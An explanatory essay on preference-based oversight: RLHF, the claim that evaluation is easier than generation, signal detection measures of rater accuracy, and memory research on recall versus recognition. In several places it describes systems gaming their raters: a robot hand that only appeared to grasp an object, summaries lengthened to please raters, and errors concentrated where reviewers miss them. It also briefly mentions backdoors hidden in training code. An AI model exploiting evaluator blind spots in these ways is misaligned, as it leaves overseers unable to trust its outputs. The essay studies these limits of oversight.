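# When people can recognise good answers that they could not produce

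## What does it mean to recognise a good answer one could not produce?

People can often recognise a good answer to a task they could not do themselves. Someone who has never written code can upload a picture to a photo-sharing website and see whether it appears. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a team of engineers needs many years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but checking that the site works is quick. The recognition advantage on a task is how much better people are at judging answers to it than at producing them, after correcting for guessing.

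AI developers rely on this advantage when they train a system on human preferences. They ask people, called raters, to judge how good each of the system's outputs is or which of two is better. Preference-based oversight means steering a system by such judgements instead of by examples or rules that people write. It can teach a system to do things that none of its raters can do, but also to produce outputs that they wrongly approve of.

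### How a system learns from judgements

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. For many goals, nobody knows how to specify the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the aim may reward behaviour nobody wanted. If a person can demonstrate the task, the system can copy the demonstration. Their method also covers tasks for which, in the paper's words, "we can only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it".

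The system produces a batch of outputs, which in 2017 were video clips one or two seconds long. A rater watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they cannot be compared. A separate neural network, the reward model, trains on the accumulated choices until its scores predict them. The original system then trains to earn high scores from the reward model, which scores the vast majority of attempts in place of the rater. As the system's behaviour changes, raters compare some of the new outputs, the reward model trains again, and the cycle repeats.

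To turn scores into predictions, Christiano and his co-authors used the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for deriving a scale from paired comparisons. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores of clips A and B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Equal scores give A a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives it about 88 per cent. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in the same way. The researchers also assumed that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which caps every prediction at 95 per cent, however far apart the scores are.

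That allowance covers only random mistakes. These are as likely to favour one clip as the other, so over enough comparisons raters still choose the better clip more often. If most raters prefer the worse clip for the same reason, their error looks the same in the data as a real preference, and the reward model will score the worse clip higher.

### The backflip

Christiano and colleagues used the method to teach a backflip to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers made 900 comparisons themselves, which took less than an hour of their time. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again. A person cannot physically demonstrate this movement for a one-legged robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work, reports that the team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a much less elegant backflip. The post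 describes the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

A backflip is easy to judge because almost everything that makes one good is visible in a two-second clip. The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters approved. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. Accepting a wrong answer, as these raters did, is a false alarm, and accepting a correct one is a hit. An agent trained on human feedback to play the video game Qbert never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge.

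In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the loop used for robots to text with few changes. They had people compare summaries, trained a model to predict the choices, and optimised a language model for the predicted preference. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones in the same dataset. Raters also tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing the longest ones allowed. Some of that preference may have been sound, since a longer summary can cover more, but the training would have made the summaries longer even if it were not.

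### Three claims in one slogan

Supporters of preference-based oversight often say that evaluation is easier than generation. The slogan can stand for any of three claims, which need different evidence:

- The effort claim: judging an answer takes less time and work than producing one.
- The accuracy claim: people judge answers correctly more often than they produce correct answers.
- The reliability claim: people accept almost no bad answers.

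The effort claim can be true while the accuracy claim is false. Anyone can glance at a page of advanced mathematics and declare it correct in seconds, but that does not make the judgement accurate. The accuracy claim can also hold without the reliability claim. Suppose that a rater cannot solve any of the hard problems she is given, but accepts 95 per cent of correct solutions and only 10 per cent of wrong ones. Her recognition advantage is large. If half of the solutions she sees are correct, about one in ten of those she accepts will be wrong. If only one in a hundred is correct, then out of a thousand solutions she will accept nine or ten correct ones and 99 wrong ones.

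How far an approved answer can be trusted depends on the mix of answers being rated as well as on the rater, and training changes that mix. Training can improve it, because a model that is able to give correct answers will give more of them when raters reward them. But while the errors that raters notice become rare, the ones they miss survive because they score as well as correct answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that these mistakes may not resemble human ones, and that systems with shared training data may make the same mistakes. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary answers could therefore be too low for answers produced after training.

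This hardly matters for a summary of a news story. A rater who misses some errors still pushes the model towards better summaries on average, so RLHF needs only the accuracy claim. It matters more for code that guards a bank's accounts, or for research that will decide how developers build the next AI system, because one bad answer there can do more harm than many good ones can make up for. Raters need not be perfect if later tests may catch some of the errors they miss, but where no such test exists, RLHF needs something close to the reliability claim.

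### Leike's case, and his doubt

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, later worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) calls it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers assess their staff in a small fraction of the time the work takes, and if they couldn't, promotions and dismissals would be close to random.

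His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time. This is good evidence for the effort claim but weaker evidence for the accuracy claim, because two committees can agree and both be wrong, and because some agreement happens by chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree 62.5 per cent of the time.

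Leike lists exceptions to the rule that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot check the contents without laboratory equipment, and many of the products sold are poor. He also warns that answers built to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest ones. His example is a backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone can plant in an AI model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who did not know about this trick would miss it when reading the training code.

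He doubts the strongest version of his own principle, in which people can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. In the discussion under another of his posts, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, he writes that if this were true, RLHF should in principle be enough to train a first useful AI alignment researcher. He thinks this unlikely, though he is not certain that RLHF will fail for the earliest such systems. He defends the weaker claim that people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than they can generate them. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said he expected RLHF to start failing when tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably. In January 2026, by then at Anthropic, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the field was still working "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what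 models produced. He considered overseeing models whose actions people no longer understand an unsolved problem.

### Easier, but easy enough?

Scher (2023), in *Five neglected work areas that could reduce AI risk*, objects that evaluation can be easier than generation but still hard in absolute terms, or too hard for the people and money available. It may also need different resources, as with the supplements, where a buyer needs a laboratory rather than a factory.

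The usual reply is that a judge can reject an answer that is too hard to check and ask for another. Leike's example is a program that relies on a large number being prime but comes with no evidence that it is. An AI assistant points out the gap, and the reviewers reject the program whether or not the number is prime. They lose some good work this way, but more computing power can produce further attempts, so he thinks rejecting good answers matters much less than accepting bad ones.

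This is a fair answer as long as raters know when they cannot tell. The people who approved the robot hand did not see it as a doubtful case. Leike's own open question about code raises the same difficulty. People can learn that a website works by running it, but if the code might be malicious, reviewers have to read it before anyone runs it. Leike concedes that rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw in it.

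One commenter on Leike's post tried to quantify the danger by imagining 2^200 texts that a human reviewer would find promising as alignment proposals, of which 2^100 are correct. A system that picked at random among the promising texts would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of choosing a correct one. Selecting harder for what looks promising would not improve those odds. An opponent answered that the same calculation would also count against proposals written by people, and that its result barely depends on the reviewer's skill, which he found obviously wrong. Others replied that human researchers are mostly trying to be right, so their proposals contain honest mistakes but few that someone has selected to look sound.

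The figures are made up, so they cannot show how large the gap is, but the difference described in the last reply is real. When people judge a colleague's work, they also rely on the colleague's honesty, which they cannot do with a system trained only to win approval. Leike argued, correctly, that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, even a human who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone. But human research might get by with weaker judges than RLHF would need.

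Alignment researchers have long disagreed about how far the principle extends. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth suggests that much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 paper, comes down to whether checking solutions is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate work that they cannot do. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that the intuition that checking is easy comes from thinking about NP, a class of computational problems whose solutions are by definition easy to check.

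### Facts, computations and taste

We may not be able to say whether the slogan is true in general if the gap between checking an answer and producing one has different causes in different tasks. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap. It is about language models, where researchers call this the generation-verification gap, but the distinction applies to people as well.

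A factual gap is the difference between recalling something and recognising it. A person who cannot name the capital of France may still say yes when asked whether it is Paris. Davidson and colleagues take this kind of gap from research on human memory, where psychologists have long compared recall with recognition. The judgement is harder when the wrong answers are plausible, so "London" is much harder to reject as the capital of France than "Banana".

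In a computational gap, an answer takes a long search to find but only a short procedure to check. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid only requires reading its rows, columns and boxes. The checker doesn't need to remember the answer or feel that it is right. The paper says that for many problems, finding a solution is provably harder than checking one. That is too strong where the claim rests on P versus NP, which is still an open question.

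The aesthetic kind includes recognising that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write it or explain what makes it great. Prose has no answer key, so there is no simple way to show that a reader who prefers the worse passage is wrong.

Many of the answers that raters see mix the three. A chatbot's answer to a medical question may combine a remembered fact, a dosage calculation and a reassuring tone, but a rater comparing two such answers just picks the better one. The reward model receives only that choice, with no record of whether the rater made it because of the arithmetic or the tone.

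## How can a recognition advantage be measured?

Suppose that people write the correct answer to 45 per cent of a set of questions, and pick it out of four options 60 per cent of the time. Most of this 15-point difference is luck rather than a recognition advantage, because someone who knows nothing still picks the right option a quarter of the time but hardly ever writes the right answer by accident.

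### Correcting for guessing

The usual correction treats each question as one that a person either knows or guesses blindly. If k is the share of questions she knows and n is the number of options, her expected score is

p = k + (1 − k)/n

Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, use this model to simulate medical and dental exams. Solving it for k gives

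k = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 60 per cent on a four-option test becomes (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 47 per cent, so the advantage above falls from 15 percentage points to about two. Examiners get the same result by deducting 1/(n − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer, where n is the number of options. The review *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* traces this method to Holzinger in 1924.

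The model leaves out partial knowledge. A student who knows none of the answers but can always rule out two of the four options will score about 50 per cent by guessing, which the formula corrects to 33 per cent. An examiner might find that too generous, but in a study of recognition, ruling out wrong answers is part of the skill. The result then depends on how plausible the wrong answers are.

A fair comparison also requires the same people to produce and judge answers to the same questions. Van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, came close to this with medical students in Leiden. The students answered 24 questions on abdominal disease twice, once by writing up to four words and once by choosing among four options. They were randomly assigned which format to take first. The researchers did not correct for guessing,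 so the last two columns show their averages after applying the formula.

| Order | Written | Four options | Four options, corrected | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written first | 51.6% | 72.5% | 63.3% | 11.7 points |
| Options first | 58.4% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 1.6 points |

The advantage nearly disappears among students who saw the options first. They may have remembered some of the options when they wrote their answers, although with 69 students in one group and 90 in the other, the difference in written scores could also be due to chance. The safest comparison uses only the test that each group took first. On those tests, students scored 51.6 per cent for writing and a corrected 60.0 per cent for choosing, an advantage of about eight points, compared with 18 in the raw scores. A study that gives both tasks to the same people should therefore have them produce their answers before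 they see any options.

Other exam data are limited but mostly point the same way. Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, pooled six groups of students from three studies and found no significant difference between the formats. One group had scored about a standard deviation higher when writing. Without that group, written scores were 0.86 standard deviations lower than multiple-choice scores. Two of the five remaining groups came from van Wijk and colleagues. The comparison also uses ordinary exam scores, so some of the difference is again luck.

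### Sensitivity and criterion

Raters often accept or reject a single answer, and seldom choose from four options of which exactly one is correct. A rater who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate, so the hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

Psychologists combine the two rates with signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Each item gives the judge some amount of evidence, such as how familiar a word feels or how guilty a defendant seems. Correct answers give more evidence on average than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. The judge says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, the criterion. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

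d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for correct answers and the average for wrong ones. A judge who cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones has a d' of 0. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. The judge is lenient if c is negative and strict if it is positive.

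A memory experiment provides numbers to work with. Gellersen, Trelle and colleagues (2021), in *Executive function and high ambiguity perceptual discrimination contribute to individual differences*, showed people 200 pictures of everyday objects for three seconds each. In one of the tests that followed, people saw either a picture from the set or a lure, such as a different backpack, and said whether they had seen that exact picture before. The 52 younger adults accepted 80 per cent of the old pictures and 35 per cent of the lures, which were hard to reject because they looked so similar. This gives

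d' = 0.84 − (−0.39) = 1.23

c = −½(0.84 − 0.39) = −0.23

The younger adults could tell old pictures from lures moderately well and leaned slightly towards yes. The 124 older adults had a higher hit rate, 83 per cent, and someone who looked only at hits would conclude that their memory was at least as good. But they also accepted 54 per cent of the lures. Their d' was about 0.85 and their c about −0.53, so they were less sensitive and more lenient. (These figures come from group averages, and differ a little from the average of each person's own d'.)

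The percentage of correct judgements depends on both sensitivity and the criterion. With equal numbers of old pictures and lures, the younger adults were right 72.5 per cent of the time and the older adults 64.5 per cent. A younger adult with the same d' of 1.23 but a strict criterion of c = 1 would accept only 35 per cent of old pictures and 5 per cent of lures, and would be right 65 per cent of the time. His score would nearly match the older adults', but the cause would be his strict criterion, and he could improve it just by saying yes more often.

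Radiologists ran into this problem before the theory existed. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 the president of a radiological society reported, with some alarm, that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. They disagreed partly because some doctors demanded more evidence than others. Radiologists were then told to read all the images leniently and re-examine the positive ones strictly.

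The distinction matters for language models too. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on a test of whether a request calls for an outside tool. Both scored about 65 per cent, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most requests, needed or not. The researchers also shifted a model's criterion, either by altering its internal activations or by training it on its own altered outputs, without significantly changing its sensitivity. Similarly, human raters who are told to be stricter should accept fewer wrong answers, but they will also reject more correct ones unless they get better at telling the two apart.

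### Checking the assumptions

The formula for d' separates sensitivity from the criterion only if the evidence follows a normal curve for both correct and wrong answers, with the same spread. Researchers cannot check this from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, but they can if they ask for graded judgements, for example from 1 (certainly wrong) to 6 (certainly correct). They count only answers rated 6 as a yes, then those rated 5 or 6, and so on, which gives five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from the same judge. A plot of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

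In recognition memory, the equal-spread assumption usually fails. According to *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes*, the evidence for old items typically varies about 1.3 times as much as the evidence for new ones. *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?* gives an example in which the evidence averages 1.25 for old items and 0 for new ones, with spreads of 1.3 and 1. Someone with this memory who accepts half of the new items as old will appear to have a d' of 0.96. If she accepts only 2 per cent of them, her apparent d' rises to 1.44, although her memory has not changed. Two groups of raters with different criteria could therefore differ in d' without differing in ability.

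The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem. It runs from 0.5 for a judge who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones to 1 for a perfect judge, and it does not assume a particular distribution of the evidence. Wixted and Mickes (2018) show in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* that the area and d' can rank two police identification procedures differently. They recommend the area for practical decisions and d' for testing theories of memory. However, researchers need the whole curve to calculate the area, and accept-or-reject verdicts supply only one point on it.

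### Choosing between two answers

The area under the ROC curve equals an unbiased judge's accuracy at forced choice, a task in which the judge sees one correct and one wrong item together and must pick the correct one. *Triangles in ROC space* (Macmillan and Creelman, 1996) credits David Green with proving this in 1964. Raters in RLHF do a similar task.

If the assumptions behind d' hold, forced-choice accuracy follows from it. The judge picks whichever item gives more evidence, so she is right when the evidence for the correct item minus the evidence for the wrong one is above zero. That difference averages d'. If the two amounts vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of √2. The probability of a correct choice is therefore

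P(correct) = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ, the reverse of z, converts standard deviations back into a proportion.

For the younger adults, 1.23/√2 is 0.87, which predicts 81 per cent correct answers. Gellersen and colleagues also tested them with each old picture next to its lure, and they chose correctly 84 per cent of the time. The older adults chose correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with the predicted 73.

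Some of this may come from the formula's assumptions. The old picture and its lure show the same kind of object, so the evidence for one probably rises and falls with the evidence for the other, and the difference between them varies less than the formula assumes. People may also do the two tasks differently. Trelle, Henson and colleagues (2017), in *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes Contribute to Age-Related Increases*, asked people whether each decision rested on remembered details or on familiarity. Familiarity contributed more to correct choices when the two pictures appeared together. When a lure appeared alone, people had to recall the original picture to notice what was different.

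Under signal detection theory, the guessing correction also gives different scores in forced-choice tests depending on the number of options. It would give the same score only if people either knew an answer or guessed blindly. A judge with a d' of 1.23 should get 81 per cent right with two options and about 62 per cent with four. The correction turns these into 62 and 50 per cent, a 12-point difference for the same ability. Recognition advantages from tests with different numbers of options are therefore not directly comparable. d' can't replace the corrected score, because a person writing an answer is not sorting right from wrong and has no d' to compare.

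A forced choice cannot measure how much evidence a rater demands before accepting an answer. In the simplest model of police line-ups that Wixted and Mickes describe, for example, a witness finds the most familiar face and identifies that person only if the face is familiar enough. If the culprit is absent, a careful witness can say so, but a witness who had to choose somebody would always pick an innocent person.

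A rater comparing two wrong answers is in the same position. She may be right about which is better, but nobody records a false alarm. About a quarter of randomly drawn pairs contain no correct answer if half of a model's answers to a question are wrong, and about 81 per cent if nine in ten are wrong. Letting raters call a pair equal, as Christiano and colleagues did, does not solve this, because two answers can be equally good or equally bad.

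A reward model trained only on comparisons can rank answers, but no particular score means that an answer is correct. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. To learn how often raters accept wrong answers, researchers also have to ask raters to judge whether each answer is correct.

### The same rater with a different mix of answers

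A short formula gives the effect of the mix of answers on what a rater approves. If w is the share of all answers that are wrong, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

wF / (wF + (1 − w)H)

The table applies this to a rater with the younger adults' rates (80 per cent hits, 35 per cent false alarms) and to the imaginary strict judge, who has the same sensitivity (35 per cent hits, 5 per cent false alarms).

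| Wrong among all answers | Wrong among accepted answers, lenient rater | Wrong among accepted answers, strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 30% | 13% |
| 90% | 80% | 58% |

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by H/F, which is about 2.3 for the lenient rater and 6.6 for the strict one. When most answers are wrong, neither increase is enough to make an accepted answer reliable. The strict rater also rejects nearly two thirds of the correct answers.

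The reliability claim, that people accept almost no bad answers, requires much higher sensitivity. Suppose a rater should still accept 80 per cent of correct answers, but at most 1 per cent of the answers she accepts may be wrong. If half of all answers are wrong, her false-alarm rate must be below 1 per cent, which requires a d' of about 3.2. If nine in ten are wrong, she needs a d' of about 4. Readers can learn little about the raters from a study that reports only how many approved answers were correct, because a better model would have raised that figure even if the raters' judgement had stayed the same.

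### Picking the best of many

Many answers are neither simply right nor simply wrong, and a judge may give each one a score. A common way to use such scores is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the judge keeps the one with the highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out how much a flawed judge gains from this. Measure quality and score on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If they jointly follow a normal distribution, then

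expected quality of the chosen answer = ρ · E[max of N]

where E[max of N] is the average of the highest of N random draws from a normal curve. The proof splits each answer's quality into ρ times its score plus a remainder unrelated to the score. Choosing the highest score raises only the part tied to the score, and the remainder still averages zero.

The best of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one. A perfect judge gains all of that, and a judge with ρ = 0.5 gains half, or 0.88. More answers can make up for a weak judge, but it takes many more. The judge with ρ = 0.5 needs a little over 30 answers to match a perfect judge choosing among four.

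The formula is exact only under the normality assumption, and Reddy M and Karmakar found results that differed greatly from its predictions. In one experiment, a statistical model judged short computer programs without running them. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with true quality, but with 4,096 programs to choose from, its picks were on average only 32 per cent as good as a perfect judge's. The opposite happened when language models judged Python code. Their scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, yet their picks from 32 programs reached 74 per cent of the best available quality. These percentages include the quality that a random pick would have had, so they overstate what the judges added. The overall correlation was also a poor guide because selection depends only on how a judge ranks the answers, particularly those near the top. A version of the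 formula based on rank correlation predicted the language models' results to within about four percentage points in the median case.

Selecting the answer a judge scores highest can also favour answers that the judge overrates. In the smallest of these experiments, the true quality of the chosen program peaked at around 512 candidates and had dropped well below that peak by 2,048, while the judge's score kept rising. In a larger version, quality levelled off instead of falling. Training a model against a judge applies the same selection pressure over many rounds, so ρ may fall as training goes on.

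## When does recognition beat recall in human memory?

Psychologists mostly test memory for particular events in two ways. After people study a list of words or pictures, they either produce the items themselves (recall) or look at items and say which ones they studied (recognition). They usually do much better at recognition. In the late 1960s, however, Endel Tulving and his colleagues began publishing experiments in which people recalled words they failed to recognise. Criss and Howard (2015) write that successful models exist for each task, but no single model covers a wide range of findings on both.

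### Searching and accepting

One explanation for why recognition usually beats recall is that it needs less information. Someone who remembers only that a word began with "st" can choose "stream" over "candle" but cannot write "stream" down. Around 1970, several psychologists proposed that recall also involves an extra step. On this two-stage account, a person trying to recall a word first searches memory for candidates and then decides whether each was on the list. A recognition test supplies the candidate, so the person only has to decide whether it was on the list.

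In the simplest version, let s be the probability that the search turns up a particular word, and a the probability that the person accepts the word once it is in front of her. Then

recall = s × a

recognition = a

If s is 0.5 and a is 0.8, she will recall 40 per cent of the words and recognise 80 per cent. Because s cannot be greater than 1, recall can equal recognition but not exceed it.

The two-stage account also implies that anything that only makes the search easier should improve recall but not affect recognition. *Encoding Processes in Recognition and Recall* (Tversky, 1973) lists several such findings from a 1970 review by Walter Kintsch. For example, organising the words on a list into related groups improves recall but not recognition. People also recall common words better than rare ones, but recognise rare words better. If recall just needed more of the same information, the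 same words should do best on both tests. The two-stage account can explain why they don't. Common words come to mind easily, but people have met them in so many places that it is hard to say whether a particular list was one of them. In a 1972 experiment by John Anderson and Gordon Bower, people studied overlapping lists of words. The more lists a word had appeared on, the easier it was to retrieve, but the harder it was to identify which lists those were.

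### Ten thousand pictures

In one experiment, people looked at 10,000 pictures. They then saw pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and chose the old one 83 per cent of the time. Corrected for guessing, this score is equivalent to remembering about 6,600 pictures, far more than anyone could describe from memory.

Huebner and Gegenfurtner (2012), in *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images*, point out that the wrong pictures in such studies looked rather different from the right ones. A viewer who remembered only that a picture showed a dog on a beach could still reject a photograph of a kitchen. These studies show that people remember something about thousands of pictures, but not how much they remember about each.

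In one experiment, 16 students saw 219 photographs for three quarters of a second each. They later chose the one they had seen 90 per cent of the time when the wrong picture was unrelated, and 79 per cent of the time when it showed the same kind of subject and had similar colours and patterns. When the wrong picture matched in only one of these ways, they still chose correctly about 89 per cent of the time. Apparently they could use either the subject or the general look of a picture, and did noticeably worse only when neither distinguished the two pictures.

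Other researchers made the pictures harder to tell apart by showing people 400 photographs of doors. Děchtěrenko and Lukavský (2022), in *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes*, report that accuracy was about 85 per cent, but fell by about 20 points when the researchers removed the details surrounding the doors. Even very familiar objects can be hard to recognise among close imitations. Nickerson and Adams (1979) found that many Americans could not pick out the correct drawing of a US penny from a set of similar wrong ones. People can tell a penny from other coins without learning which way the head faces.

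Memory for pictures can be quite detailed. In a study that Huebner and Gegenfurtner describe, people viewed 2,500 objects and then tried to pick the one they had seen from each pair of pictures. They were right 92 per cent of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, and 87 per cent when it showed the same object in a different state. Scores would be lower if people judged pictures one at a time. According to signal detection theory, an unbiased judge who gets 87 per cent right on pairs should, with the same sensitivity, get only about 79 per cent right on single pictures.

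Děchtěrenko and Lukavský tested people on single pictures, with lures that were particularly hard to reject. They showed 28 people cropped sections of large photographs for three seconds each. After every five photographs, they showed a small patch and asked whether it had appeared in one of those five. They warned people that some patches would look similar and told them to accept only exact matches. People correctly accepted 73 per cent of the patches they had seen. They wrongly accepted 19 per cent of patches from new photographs and 59 per cent of patches from the cropped-out parts of the photographs they had seen.

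### Recollection and familiarity

Many psychologists think people can recognise an item in two ways, through familiarity or recollection. Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues (2021), in *Recallable but not recognizable*, describe familiarity as an intuitive feeling of having met something recently, and recollection as retrieving the details and context of the earlier encounter. Someone who sees a face at a bus stop and is sure she knows it, but cannot say from where, has familiarity without recollection. Either can be enough to say yes in a recognition test. Recall usually requires recollection, because an item has to come to mind before it can feel familiar.

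People also infer whether they have seen something. Anderson and Bower (1974), in *A propositional theory of recognition memory*, give the example of someone who remembers seeing the word "cat" in red ink and knows that every word on the list was in red. She can conclude that "cat" was on the list without directly remembering it there. If she remembers the studied words vividly, she may also decide that a word is new because she has no such memory of it.

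Familiarity is a poor guide when a new item is closely related to what someone studied. In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task, people study lists of words that all relate to one missing word. A list might contain "blouse", "sleeves", "collar" and "button" but not "shirt". In the second experiment of *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm* (Huff, Bodner and Gretz, 2020), 68 students studied ten such lists and then took a recognition test. They wrongly accepted 58 per cent of the missing words, such as "shirt", and 16 per cent of weakly related words, such as "tie".

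Half of these students had read the words aloud. They accepted 66 per cent of the central lures, compared with 83 per cent of the studied words. The other half had to unscramble each word before reading it, which made the words more distinctive, but they still accepted 51 per cent of the central lures. People in such experiments often report consciously recollecting the lure, so asking them whether they remember it would not catch every error.

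Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that people store the general theme of a list separately from its exact words, and the lure fits the theme. The other is that reading "blouse" and "collar" brings "shirt" to mind, and people later mistake that thought for a word they read. Huff and colleagues cite evidence that both may contribute.

The table compares how people in these experiments responded to unrelated and closely related wrong items. The last two columns show d' calculated from the average rates.

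| Experiment | Right items accepted | Unrelated wrong items accepted | Related wrong items accepted | d', unrelated | d', related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs, Huebner and Gegenfurtner | 84% | 3% | 18% | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Patches of photographs, Děchtěrenko and Lukavský | 73% | 19% | 59% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Words read aloud, Huff and colleagues | 83% | 18% | 66% | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The unrelated wrong items in the last row are central lures from lists the students had not studied. In each row the same people judged both kinds of wrong item, so the drop in d' comes from the items rather than the people.

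### When recall wins

The simple two-stage account assumes that recall and recognition draw on the same stored information. Tversky tested this by showing people 30 line drawings of objects with their names. Some expected a recall test, in which they would write down the names. Others expected a recognition test, in which they would tell each drawing from a similar one with the same name. On the recognition test, people who had expected it got 88 to 90 per cent of the drawings right, while those who had expected recall got 72 or 73 per cent. In another experiment, she advised people who were expecting recall to look for groups of related objects. They recalled 62 per cent of the names, compared with 40 per cent for people expecting recognition, but were again worse at telling the drawings apart.

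Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, found that people could fail to recognise words they had just recalled. Sixteen psychology students learned 48 pairs of words, such as "tooth" and "ache" or "air" and "port", until they could twice in a row recall the second word of every pair when shown the first. They then had unlimited time to find the 48 second words in an alphabetical list of 96. On average they missed 4.6, about 10 per cent. Tulving thought "tooth" was a better reminder of having learned "ache" than "ache" was on its own. He argued that recall cannot beat recognition if both tests provide the same cues, but can if the cues differ.

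According to Tulving's encoding specificity principle, a cue helps to the extent that a person stored it together with the item she is trying to remember (Koriat, Goldsmith and Halamish, 2008). Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, compared weak cues with strong ones. "White" strongly suggests "black" to most people, while "train" hardly does. People who had studied 24 words without cues recalled 16 or 17 of them when they unexpectedly received strong cues. But people who had got used to studying and recalling words with weak cues, and then received strong ones instead, recalled only five or six. For someone who had learned "black" with "train", "white" was little or no better than no cue. In an earlier experiment without this practice, strong cues still helped people who had studied the words with weak ones, though less than they helped other people. The researchers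 suspected that some of the people who had studied with weak cues had ignored them.

Tulving and Thomson then turned the two-stage account into an experiment in 1973. If recall consists of finding candidates and recognising the right one, people should be able to carry out the two steps separately. Hannon and Craik (2001), in *Encoding specificity revisited*, describe the procedure:

1. People studied words next to weak cues, for example "water" next to "whisky".
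2. They saw a new cue with a strong link to the word but to a different aspect of its meaning, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that it brought to mind. Often one of these was "water".
3. They looked through the words they had written and circled any that they had studied.
4. They saw the original cues, such as "whisky", and tried to recall the words that went with them.

In the first experiment, people recognised only 24 per cent of the studied words they had written down, but with the original cues they recalled 63 per cent of the studied words. The two percentages do not cover exactly the same words, because people did not write down every studied word in the second step, but this could hardly explain so large a gap. On the simple two-stage account, a recognition rate of 24 per cent should have limited recall to about 24 per cent or less.

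The same effect, known as recognition failure, also occurs with knowledge people acquired long before an experiment. In *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory* (1978), Paul Muter asked people which surnames on a list belonged to famous people. They failed to pick out 53 per cent of the names they later recalled from a description. Someone may pass over "Cooper" on such a list but recall it as the surname of James Fenimore, who wrote *The Last of the Mohicans*.

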